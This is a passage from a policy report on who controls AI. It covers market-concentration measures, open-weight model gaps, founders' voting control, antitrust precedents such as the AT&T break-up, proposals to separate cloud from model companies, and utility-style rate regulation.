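The other companies shared the remaining 38%, and none had more than about 4%. They could add at most 38 × 4, or 152, so the total was below 1,600. The market was not highly concentrated by the agencies' standard, even though three companies took 62% of the money.

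A year later, the index had fallen further. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports Synergy's shares as 26% for Amazon, 19% for Microsoft and 16% for Google, which together contribute 1,293 points to the index. The smaller companies on Synergy's list add about 65. Other analysts' estimates differ by a few percentage points. The research firm Omdia put Microsoft at 22% and Google at 11% in late 2025, according to Computer Weekly. Using Omdia's shares in the 2025 calculation would raise the index by only 36 points.

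A low score means that businesses buying cloud services have several sellers to choose from. The index is a poor measure of power over AI, partly because it leaves out compute that companies keep for their own use. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but the index did not count it because Meta had no cloud business.

Synergy also lists Anthropic as an independent cloud company with 2% of the market. Anthropic rents nearly all its compute from other companies, including Amazon and Google, which rank first and third on the list. The index cannot measure this kind of dependence between competitors.

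The result also depends heavily on how the market is defined. If it includes only the five laboratories in the table, their shares of compute use are about 28%, 26%, 19%, 16% and 10%, and the HHI is about 2,200, well above the agencies' threshold. If it includes all the AI compute in operation, which Epoch puts at about 16 million H100 equivalents, the same laboratories have 11%, 10%, 7%, 6% and 4%, and contribute a little over 300 points to the HHI. The higher figure is more relevant if only these laboratories can build the most capable systems, and the lower one if anyone with enough chips could.

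Even if the market is defined correctly, the HHI measures only companies' relative sizes. If every company's compute grew tenfold, the index would stay the same, even though each could train a far more powerful model.

### Who holds the strongest models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. If such a model matches a company's private model in capability, the company no longer controls who can use AI that capable. Researchers therefore measure how long open-weight models take to catch up with private ones.

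In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compares models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model, 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

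To get these numbers, Raschka takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The gap has grown by a day each day since, and will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. Earlier gaps at release were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, which show no steady trend.

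Other measurements mostly give longer gaps. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own capabilities index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a gap of six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. One plausible reason is that developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. The three-month gap for Kimi is therefore probably at the low end for abilities that matter to control.

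All these gaps leave out the time before a closed model's release. Suppose a laboratory uses a new model internally for four months and then sells access to it, and an equally good open-weight model appears three months later. The published gap is three months, but nobody outside the laboratory could run such a model on their own hardware for seven months, unless a rival had built one too. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores earlier with private models. A gap in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. If AI improves faster, a company with a three-month lead has a larger advantage.

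Open weights also don't give everyone the same power, because running them takes compute. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 1.1 terabytes and need the memory of at least 14 H100s. A small company can rent that many, but a laboratory with a million H100s could run about 70,000 copies at once. Requiring developers to publish their weights would end their exclusive control of a model but would not change this difference in scale.

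### Founders' votes

The separation of votes from ownership is easiest to measure at SpaceX, which owns xAI. Its Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. According to its May 2026 filing, Elon Musk held 12.3% of Class A shares, 93.6% of Class B shares and 85.1% of all votes (investingLive, 2026).

Musk's share of the equity is less clear. A month earlier, The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) reported that he owned about 42% of the company and held 79% of the votes. The percentages in the May filing imply that he owns roughly half. They are consistent with each other only if there are about 86 Class B shares for every 100 Class A shares. Musk would then own about 12 of the Class A shares and 80 of the Class B, or 92 of the 186.

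Those figures describe SpaceX before its planned sale of shares to the public. The new shares had one vote each, so selling $75 billion of them at a valuation of $1.75 trillion, the targets that The Next Web reported, would have reduced his share of the votes only from 85.1% to about 84%. His share would fall below half only if SpaceX issued more than three new Class A shares for every existing share of either class.

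Even that would not give other shareholders control of the board. SpaceX's amended filing, the *S-1/A*, gives Class B shareholders the right to elect a majority of the directors on their own. Musk holds nearly all the Class B shares, so he can choose that majority however many Class A shares the company sells.

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes in 2025 with about 14% of the shares. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over half the votes at its parent, Alphabet, with about 6% of the shares. This small stake is enough for a majority because nearly half of Alphabet's shares carry no votes. Neither founder has a majority alone, so they control the company only if they vote together.

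A founder with 61% of the votes wins an ordinary shareholder vote as surely as one with 85%, but his company can issue less new voting stock before he loses his majority. Meta could sell one-vote shares equal to about half of its existing stock before Zuckerberg fell below 50%. That limit does not apply to the nonvoting shares it announced in October, because issuing them does not reduce his share of the votes.

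### Directors chosen without matching equity

At Anthropic and OpenAI, bodies with a small stake or none can choose directors. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangement is meant to ensure that the trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trustees hold a special class of stock, Class T, that lets them elect and remove some of the directors.

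The trustees' power was designed to grow from electing one of Anthropic's five directors to electing two and eventually three, a majority, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic announced the appointment of one of their choices, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trustees can thus gain control of the board without any claim on the company's profits, whereas buyers of Meta's new shares get a claim on profits but no votes.

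Anthropic's Trust is easier to remove than a founder who holds a majority of votes. Under the company's original design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. At Meta, Zuckerberg can block any such change with his own votes.

OpenAI gives similar rights to a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. When the company restructured in October 2025, the Foundation received about 26% of the equity and the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors. New share sales can reduce its stake without affecting that right. However, most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time, so they were largely supervising themselves.

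OpenAI's history also shows that a legal right to replace managers can be hard to use. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and he returned within days. The board had the votes to dismiss him, but the company depended on employees and a compute supplier that the board did not control, and share registers do not record that dependence.

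### What companies do not publish

The largest gap in the data is how companies divide their compute internally. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but that business both rents chips to outsiders and runs Google's own Gemini models for corporate customers. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta used roughly half of its chips to recommend posts and advertisements. Meta has since shifted its priorities towards frontier AI, and its current split is unknown.

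Companies disclose even less about how they split compute between training new models and serving customers. Epoch estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025. OpenAI's account of how it moved chips between training jobs in August is unusually detailed, but it gives percentages rather than chip counts.

Cloud contracts are mostly secret too, so outsiders generally can't tell whether a supplier is allowed to cut off a laboratory early or who gets priority when chips are scarce. Laboratories also don't routinely publish which employees can copy the weights of an unreleased model or give it instructions. A small group with that access could use the model without holding any shares.

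These gaps would make some limits hard to enforce from public information. If regulators capped each laboratory's share of compute use, they would need to know where Google DeepMind falls between 1 million and 2.5 million H100 equivalents. At the top of that range, it would have used more compute than any other laboratory at the end of 2025, and at the bottom it would probably have ranked behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

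## Antitrust cases and studies of past break-ups

Antitrust agencies can make companies hand over contracts and internal documents that outsiders never see. But they can stop conduct they find there only if it breaks a law, and US antitrust law deals with competition between companies and sets no general limit on their size or power.

### What US antitrust law covers

Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids companies from monopolising a market. A company breaks this law only if it has monopoly power, roughly the ability to raise prices or shut out competitors, and gained or kept that power through exclusionary conduct. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court distinguished such conduct from growth due to "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident".

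The Clayton Act of 1914 covers two other ways of gaining power over competitors. Section 7 forbids a company from buying another company's shares or assets if the purchase may substantially lessen competition. The government doesn't have to prove a monopoly, but the section applies only to acquisitions. Section 8 forbids one person from being a director or officer of two competing corporations, with exceptions when competing products make up only a small part of their sales.

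Holding a large amount of compute breaks none of these rules. Suppose a company buys half of next year's AI chips at the market price and trains a model that nobody can match. It has not bought a competitor or shared directors with one. It got ahead by spending more and making a better product, which section 2 allows. Its market share may also be too small to count as a monopoly. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, Judge Learned Hand thought 90% of a market was enough, doubted that 60 or 64% was, and was certain that 33% was not. Google, the largest owner, has about a quarter of the world's AI compute.

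A company could break the law by buying chips to keep them from its competitors. In *Weyerhaeuser* (2007), a sawmill accused a larger company of bidding up the price of logs to drive it out of business. The Supreme Court required proof that the buyer had paid so much that it sold its own products at a loss, and that it would probably recover the loss later. That would be hard to prove against a laboratory with an obvious use for every chip it buys. A contract that stopped a chipmaker from supplying anyone else would be easier to challenge.

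Model weights and founders' votes are even harder to reach through antitrust law. With narrow exceptions, American companies may choose whom they do business with, so a laboratory can ordinarily refuse to share its weights. A founder's extra votes determine who runs a company, and antitrust law leaves that decision to shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg holds 61% of the votes at Meta, and holding 100% would not break antitrust law either.

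### AT&T's patents

Courts can impose strong remedies once a company has broken the law or agreed to settle. Much of the evidence on how well these remedies work comes from AT&T, whose Bell System dominated American telephone service for most of the twentieth century. Its operating companies ran the networks, its subsidiary Western Electric made the equipment, and scientists at its Bell Laboratories invented the transistor.

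In 1949, the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T, alleging that the group had shut other manufacturers out of the equipment market. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Defense Department, which relied on Bell Laboratories for military research, lobbied to keep the group together. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its 7,820 existing patents, 1.3% of all US patents in force, free of charge to almost anyone who asked. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

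Watzinger and colleagues estimate the effect by comparing 4,533 of Bell's patents with about 70,000 patents held by others. The comparison patents came from the same years and fields, and other inventors had cited them equally often before the lawsuit. Inventors have to cite the earlier patents they build on, so citations roughly measure how much others used Bell's technology. The two groups received similar numbers of citations until 1954, when AT&T offered to settle by licensing all its patents for reasonable royalties. Over the next few years, other companies cited Bell's patents about 17% more than the comparison predicts. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6% among large, old companies.

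All of this gain came from outside the telecommunications industry. Watzinger and colleagues find no increase for the roughly 42% of Bell's patents that were mainly useful for telephones and telegraphs. Manufacturers could now use these patents for free, but Bell's operating companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. Citations are an imperfect measure, partly because patent examiners add some of them. The contrast between industries is still persuasive, because the same free licences helped other inventors only where Bell did not control the customers.

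### How far licensing weights resembles licensing patents

An order to license model weights would give competitors much more of a leading company's technology than an order to license patents. A patent is already public, so a licence only removes the threat of a lawsuit, and the licensee still has to design the product and build a factory. A company that receives model weights has a finished product, which it can run on rented chips the same day. The order would also be harder to reverse than a patent licence, because a court can't be sure that a company has deleted every copy of a file.

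Model weights become outdated much faster than patents. US patents lasted 17 years at the time of the 1956 decree, and the Bell patents in the study had about four years left on average. The best open-weight models already catch up with closed models within months, so an order that covered only existing weights would soon have little effect. An order that covered all future models would go further than the 1956 decree, which let AT&T charge reasonable royalties on later patents.

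Such an order could also discourage developers from training new models. Bell's own follow-on research fell only slightly after the decree, but Watzinger and colleagues attribute this to regulation that let the company earn a set return on its investments, which AI developers are not guaranteed.

The failure of free licences in the telephone industry suggests that free weights would not be enough either. A start-up with a free model needs chips to serve its customers, and most of those chips belong to companies with their own models. The start-up would still be better placed than a telephone manufacturer was in 1956, because several cloud companies compete to rent out chips.

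### The break-up of 1984

In 1974, the Justice Department sued AT&T again, under section 2. It alleged that AT&T's local companies had refused to connect competing long-distance carriers and other manufacturers' equipment, and had steered most of their purchases to Western Electric. AT&T settled in January 1982. Two years later, its local companies became seven independent regional ones, known as the Baby Bells. They had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their networks and could not manufacture equipment. AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories.

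*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) describes the Bell case as the only break-up of a monopolist under section 2 in the past hundred years. It compares 232 groups of technologies in which Bell had at least five patents in the decade before the lawsuit with 6,144 related groups in which Bell had fewer. Patenting grew at about the same pace in both sets until 1982, then diverged. From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed 19% more patents in Bell's fields than expected from the trend in the related groups (95% confidence interval 7 to 31%), or about 1,065 extra patents a year. Firms that already held patents produced 63% of the increase, which suggests that many capable competitors had been waiting to enter the market.

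Many people had feared that a break-up would ruin Bell Laboratories. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate how many patents Bell would have filed without one by combining the patent counts of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, which together had followed Bell's closely. By this estimate, Bell's successors filed 107 fewer patents a year than Bell would have, a drop of 24%. But a similar comparison shows that they filed about 16 more a year of the patents that later inventors cite most. The estimate of the drop is less reliable than the main result because it rests on three companies. The government dropped its antitrust suit against IBM, which makes up almost half of the combination, on the day AT&T settled. If that encouraged IBM to patent more, the estimate exaggerates Bell's decline.

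Equipment purchases are better evidence about control than patents, because patents measure innovation, which can rise while one company still controls a market. The Bell companies bought 92% of their telecommunications equipment from Western Electric in 1982, but only 58% by 1986. The number of firms making telephone and telegraph equipment rose by more than half between 1982 and 1987. AT&T could no longer decide whose equipment the local networks used, a power it would have kept if its profits had only been taxed.

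The decree also imposed a duty to provide equal access and a ban on manufacturing, so the study can't isolate the effect of the split. Watzinger and Schnitzer find a similar rise of about 15% in oil patents after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911. Standard Oil had used its control of oil transport against other refiners, much as Bell had used its local networks. Both companies controlled a bottleneck that competitors could hardly avoid, and it is less clear that any AI company does.

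Break-ups can also be slow and temporary. Ten years passed between the government's lawsuit and the separation of the Baby Bells from AT&T. If the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter kept growing at its recent rate of about 2.5-fold a year, it would increase nearly 10,000-fold in that time. In 2005, SBC, one of the Baby Bells, bought AT&T and took its name.

### The partnerships between cloud companies and AI laboratories

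The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, can order companies to provide information without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it used this power to study Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The resulting FTC staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), reports that Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The laboratories had agreed to spend a large part of this money on their investors' cloud services, so that part would return to the investors as revenue.

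Amazon and Google reportedly held only nonvoting shares in Anthropic. But FTC staff found that cloud companies had other ways to influence their partners. Depending on the partnership, these included rights to be consulted, exclusive or preferential access to products, and access to the laboratory's intellectual property and financial data. Some partners could place engineers in each other's companies. Internal documents showed that at least some of the companies had considered whether a cloud company might buy its partner outright.

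A list of shareholders' votes would therefore miss much of this influence, and the rules on mergers may miss it too. Companies generally have to notify the agencies before large purchases of voting shares or assets, but not before purchases of nonvoting shares. Section 7 can still apply to purchases of nonvoting shares, though the agencies may learn of them later.

In one of the partnerships, one person served on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for more than three years. Microsoft later had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board, but gave up the seat in 2024. Section 8 of the Clayton Act limits when competing companies can share directors or officers, but does not mention observers. FTC staff did not conclude whether anything in the partnerships was illegal.

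They did list possible harms. A cloud company might favour its partner when chips are scarce or use a laboratory's secrets to improve its own models, and a laboratory might find it too costly to change suppliers. Two of the five commissioners objected to this part. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson supported publishing the contract terms but advised readers to skip the discussion of harms, or read it "with tremendous skepticism", because a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions. He also wanted the FTC to prevent the big technology companies from controlling AI innovators to blunt competition. President Trump made him FTC chairman three days later.

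Ferguson's criticism is fair, because the contracts show what cloud companies could do to the laboratories, and the staff did not establish that the companies had done it. But a company can have power over another without using it, so the contract terms are themselves valuable evidence for a study of control.

### The Google rulings and other cases

The most important recent antitrust rulings on technology companies concern Google's older businesses. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make it the default search engine. Google paid Apple alone about $20 billion in 2022.

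In September 2025, Mehta barred Google from making exclusive distribution contracts, including ones for its AI app, Gemini, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. But he did not make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let it keep paying for default placement. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) reports that Mehta allowed the payments because a ban would hurt the companies that received them and because competition from AI might already threaten Google's position in search. The growth of AI therefore helped Google keep a practice that had supported its monopoly, even though Google is itself a leading AI company.

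A second judge, Leonie Brinkema, found in April 2025 that Google had illegally tied together two of its tools for selling advertising space on websites. The government asked her to make Google sell part of this business. In an opinion made public on 16 September 2026, she refused and instead ordered Google to change its conduct, Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz* reports. Vaheesan, whose employer, the Open Markets Institute, filed briefs supporting the government in both cases, argues that the judges left Google with the means it had used to break the law. He points out that the Supreme Court has called forced sales the "most effective" antitrust remedy.

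Neither case is over. The government has asked an appeals court in Washington to uphold Mehta's finding of monopoly but to stop Google from sharing search revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Several states argue that without such a ban, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google replies that it won customers by competing on the merits, and that doing so is never illegal. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Google is also appealing in the advertising case, and the Justice Department has kept open the option of appealing.

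The FTC's case against Meta shows how quickly a market can change during a lawsuit. The agency sued in 2020 over Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In November 2025, a judge ruled that Meta had no monopoly by then, because it competed with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC has appealed, and the US Chamber of Commerce has urged the court not to revive the case, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*. The AI market could change much sooner, which could weaken a lawsuit over a merger of AI companies in the same way.

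Some private plaintiffs have brought antitrust claims about AI itself. In August 2025, xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, alleging that Apple's agreement to build ChatGPT into the iPhone shut out competing chatbots such as its own Grok. Like the search case, the lawsuit is about a contract for reaching customers. Even if xAI won completely, the case would not change how much compute OpenAI uses or who can run its models.

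### Structural separation

Congress could require structural separation between the levels of a supply chain without waiting for a company to break the law. In *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), Lina Khan proposes reviving this requirement for online platforms. Khan, who was chair of the FTC when the study of AI partnerships later began, argues that a platform has a conflict of interest when it competes with the businesses that depend on it. In 2016, for example, Spotify complained that Apple had blocked a new version of the Spotify app while promoting Apple Music. A platform can also watch which products sell well and copy them.

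A court could order Apple to treat Spotify fairly, but Apple would still profit from treating it badly. Apple would have much less reason to do so if it had no music service. Khan argues that courts and agencies also struggle to supervise complicated conduct rules, whereas a separation rule changes the company's incentives.

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, apply this idea to AI. They divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and suggest separating cloud companies from the companies that make models and applications. A cloud company would then sell compute much as a utility sells electricity. Their precedent is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped railways from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they had a stake. Such a rule is easy to enforce because officials only need to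 check who owns what, rather than compare the prices and waiting times of thousands of customers. But an independent cloud company could still overcharge some customers or refuse to serve them, so Narechania and Sitaraman would add non-discrimination duties.

Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, goes further and proposes a "Glass-Steagall for AI", which Congress could pass if the AI investment boom ends in a crash. The original Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banking from investment banking and forced J. P. Morgan to split in two. Congress repealed much of it in 1999. Under the proposed law, companies that develop AI models, or software that uses AI, could not own data centres, cloud services, chip businesses or power plants, though they could still rent compute. The table shows the main changes Ramzanali expects.

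| Company | What it would have to do |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | Sell or spin off Google Cloud and its chip, energy, connectivity and data-centre businesses |
| Amazon | Split its cloud and chip businesses from its shopping business, with no stakes in Anthropic or OpenAI on the cloud side |
| Microsoft | Spin off its cloud service, Azure, with its data centres and chips |
| Nvidia | Sell its stakes in companies that make AI models and applications |
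| OpenAI | Leave its data-centre joint ventures and sell its stakes in the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave |
| SpaceX | Undo its merger with xAI or give up its plans for data centres in space |

Ramzanali's main aim is financial stability. Cloud and chip companies that own parts of AI laboratories have a reason to subsidise them, and the laboratories spend the money on more cloud services and chips. Independent suppliers would have less reason to finance their own customers, so a fall in demand for AI would be less likely to bring down the whole industry. Ramzanali's historical example is IBM, which decided under antitrust pressure in 1969 to sell software separately from its computers. He credits that decision with starting the modern software industry. One success is weak evidence for a much wider rule, especially as IBM stayed in both businesses.

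The rule is very broad as written. A bank that develops its own AI software to detect fraud and runs it in its own data centre would seem to break the rule. Congress would probably have to exempt companies that don't sell AI or compute.

Ramzanali's proposal would stop Google from combining chips, data centres and leading models, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute, could carry on much as before. It would not limit how many chips a laboratory rents, so a company with enough money could still train a model far larger than anyone else's.

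The proposal would also leave a conflict of interest in place, since the same company could still sell both models and applications. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* describes how Anthropic cut off Windsurf, whose coding tool used Anthropic's models, when Anthropic was starting to offer its own coding agent. Ramzanali considers a more detailed separation but thinks splitting models from applications may be too difficult at present, because companies develop products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code together with the models behind them. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* includes a version that would keep model companies out of other AI markets, and Senator Sanders's bill also has a separation clause.

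### The costs of separation

Separating two companies can raise prices. Suppose customers buy Q = 10 − P units of an AI service at a price P, and the service costs nothing to provide. A monopolist that owns both the cloud and the model earns P(10 − P), which is highest at a price of 5, where it sells 5 units and makes a profit of 25.

Now suppose that the cloud and the model belong to separate monopolists. The cloud company charges the model company w for the compute behind each unit. The model company earns (P − w)(10 − P), so its best price is:

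P = (10 + w) / 2

It therefore sells (10 − w) / 2 units, and the cloud company earns w(10 − w) / 2. The cloud company earns the most when w is 5, and the model company then charges customers 7.5. Both companies add a margin to the price, which economists call double marginalisation. The table also gives the consumer surplus, which is the most customers would have paid for what they buy minus what they actually pay.

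| Structure | Price | Units sold | Companies' total profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monopolist owns the cloud and the model | 5 | 5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Separate cloud and model monopolists | 7.5 | 2.5 | 18.75 | 3.1 |
| Cloud monopolist and many competing model companies | 5 | 5 | 25 | 12.5 |

In the second case, separation makes customers pay more and buy half as much, and the companies earn less in total. Competition between model companies shrinks the second margin. With five identical model companies, each choosing how much to sell, the price would be about 5.8. The companies could also avoid the problem with a different contract. If the cloud company charged a fixed annual fee and nothing per unit, even a single model company would choose a price of 5.

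Defenders of separation reply that the example leaves out a motive to discriminate, which separation removes. Suppose a cloud company makes $2 billion a year by renting chips to a laboratory. If it refuses to renew the contract and the laboratory can't find chips elsewhere, the laboratory's customers will have to switch to other models. A cloud company with its own model might gain $3 billion from them and come out $1 billion ahead. An independent cloud company would lose $2 billion and gain nothing from the switch, so it would renew.

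Some economists doubt that this motive is common. In the last row of the table, the cloud monopolist earns 25 without owning any model company, the same as if it owned them all, so it would gain nothing by driving them out. Khan's article lists exceptions, such as when excluding other companies lets a platform charge different customers different prices or capture revenue from outside its main market. Price regulation can also create a motive. Regulators limited what Bell could charge for local calls, so it may have wanted to profit from equipment instead, though Watzinger and Schnitzer call this debatable.

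Both the drawbacks and the benefits of separation depend on how much competition there is. If a laboratory can easily rent chips from another supplier, a cloud company with its own model loses $2 billion by refusing to serve it and gains little. That may be why Google rents compute to Anthropic while competing with it. Separation matters more when chips are so scarce that a laboratory can't rent them elsewhere.

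Separation could also make it harder to design chips, data centres and models to work together, as Google does. FTC staff found that cloud companies and independent laboratories had planned to develop chips together under contract, which suggests that this problem is smaller than it seems. Narechania and Sitaraman would let regulators keep chips and cloud services together if that proved more efficient.

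A break-up may leave the same people in control of the resulting companies. When a company spins off a business, it usually gives its shareholders shares in the new company in proportion to those they already own. After the Standard Oil break-up, John D. Rockefeller and the other shareholders owned parts of all the successor companies. If Alphabet spun off Google Cloud with the same classes of shares, Larry Page and Sergey Brin would together start with just over half the votes in both companies. Elon Musk would likewise control both companies if SpaceX spun off xAI. To prevent this, Congress would have to ban common control as well as common ownership, and founders would have to give up their votes in one of the two companies.

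## The record of public-utility regulation and its proposed use for AI

Public-utility regulation restricts how a company may treat its customers without breaking it up or changing its owners. American governments have used it for railways, gas, electricity and telephones, and several policy groups now want to extend it to cloud computing and AI models.

### Natural monopoly and the duties of a utility

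A market is a natural monopoly if one company can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. Suppose it costs $100 million to lay water pipes through a town. A second water company would have to lay its own set, so residents would pay for $200 million of pipes when one set could carry all the water. But a single company could charge as much as people would pay to avoid going without water. Governments have often let the single company remain but put it under a commission. The company has to serve everyone in its area who asks, treat similar customers alike and charge only the rates that the commission approves.

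The duties to serve and to treat customers alike are much older than the theory. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) traces them back at least to the Roman Empire. They also apply to markets with several sellers. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court let Illinois cap the prices of Chicago's grain elevators, the warehouses that handled the region's harvest on its way east. Nine firms controlled the elevators, but they agreed on their prices.

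AI models have the cost structure of a natural monopoly, since training one is very expensive and serving another customer is cheap. Two laboratories that train equally good models duplicate their spending, as two water companies would by laying pipes along the same street. But at least five laboratories do so, and open-weight models catch up within months. A model may be out of date within a year, whereas water pipes last for decades, so the leading laboratory has to keep improving its models to stay ahead. Cloud computing also has large economies of scale, yet Amazon, Microsoft and Google all run very large cloud businesses.

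A better argument for treating AI as a utility is that customers become dependent on their supplier. A business that has built its products on one company's cloud or model may be unable to switch quickly, even if it had several suppliers to choose from at the start.

### Approved rates and the reward for holding capital

Commissions traditionally set a utility's rates so that it can earn a certain amount in total:

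allowed revenue = operating costs + permitted return × capital base

The capital base is what the company has invested in plant and equipment, minus depreciation. For example, an AI utility might have $20 billion of chips and data centres and operating costs of $6 billion a year, including depreciation. If the commission permits a return of 8%, the utility's allowed revenue is $6 billion + 0.08 × $20 billion, or $7.6 billion. If customers use 3.8 billion chip-hours in the year, the price is $2 per chip-hour.

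In 1962, the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that this formula can encourage a company to hold too much capital. Let s be the permitted return, r the return investors require and K the capital base. A company that earns the full permitted return makes (s − r)K more profit than investors require. If investors in the AI utility require 6%, this extra profit is 2% of $20 billion, or $400 million a year. If the company buys another $10 billion of chips and the commission accepts them into the capital base, the extra profit rises to $600 million. If its engineers instead find a way to do the same work with half the original chips, and the company sells the rest, the extra profit falls to $200 million.

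Averch and Johnson derive how far the company will go. It keeps adding capital until the revenue from one more dollar of it has fallen to:

r − λ(s − r) / (1 − λ)

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how tightly the limit on profit binds. If λ is 0.5, the utility buys chips until the last dollar spent on them brings in 4 cents a year, although investors require 6 cents.

An electricity company that overinvests wastes its customers' money, but a spare power station gives it little control over anyone. Spare compute is more dangerous because its owner can train models on it. An AI utility under this formula would have a reason to hold more chips than its customers need, at their expense, and could use the idle ones for its own research unless the commission stopped it.

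Commissions can weaken this incentive by leaving equipment out of the capital base if it is not "used and useful" to customers, and many require utilities to get permission before building a power station. A commission can also cap prices and let the company keep any savings, as Britain did with British Telecom in 1984. A price cap does not reward extra capital, but the cost of computing changes so fast that a commission would have to revise the cap constantly.

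### What rate regulation achieved

The classic study of whether commissions lower prices is *What Can Regulators Regulate?* (Stigler and Friedland, 1962). It compares electricity rates in American states with and without commissions in several years between 1912 and 1937, allowing for differences in urban population, fuel prices, hydroelectric power and income. The study found no significant effect on average rates, nor any effect on shareholders' returns. Stigler and Friedland suggested that electricity companies had less monopoly power than people assumed, and that commissions could not really control a company's costs and output.

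A weakness of the study is that it partly compares state regulation with city regulation, because many cities in the states without commissions regulated electricity companies through the terms for using their streets. States also chose when to create a commission. *The Demand for State Regulation of the Electric Utility Industry* (Jarrell, 1978) found that the states that acted early had lower prices and profits beforehand than those that acted later. Prices and profits in the early states then rose relative to the others. Jarrell concluded that the commissions had protected electricity companies from competition. The earlier prices may also have been too low to pay for new power stations, in which case some of the increase was useful.

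Newer research supports Averch and Johnson. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Werner and Jarvis, 2022) uses American rate cases going back to the 1980s to estimate that commissions allowed returns on shareholders' money 0.5 to 5.5 percentage points above various benchmarks, and that each extra point led utilities to invest about 5% more in new capital. *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?* (Cicala, 2015) examines states that stopped basing power plants' revenue on their costs. Compared with similar plants elsewhere, plants in these states paid about 12% less for coal and chose ways of cutting sulphur pollution that needed less equipment. Tests in the 1970s gave mixed results, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

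An AI commission would probably have a harder job than electricity commissions have had. Electricity is the same product from year to year, and commissions still struggled to determine what it should cost. An AI commission would have to decide whether a laboratory's $5 billion training run was prudent, relying mostly on the laboratory's own information.

Rate regulation also works poorly for risky research. Suppose a new model costs $10 billion to develop and has a one in four chance of success. Each success would have to bring in $40 billion on average to cover its own cost and that of the failures, but a permitted return of 8% on the successful model's cost would allow only $10.8 billion. The commission could let the company charge customers for failed models, but customers would then bear the risk of research they had not chosen.

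### Equal treatment on railways and the internet

Non-discrimination duties have a separate history. In the 1870s, railways gave Standard Oil secret rebates that its competitors could not get. Congress responded to complaints about such practices with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which required "reasonable and just" rates, banned discrimination between customers and made railways publish their prices.

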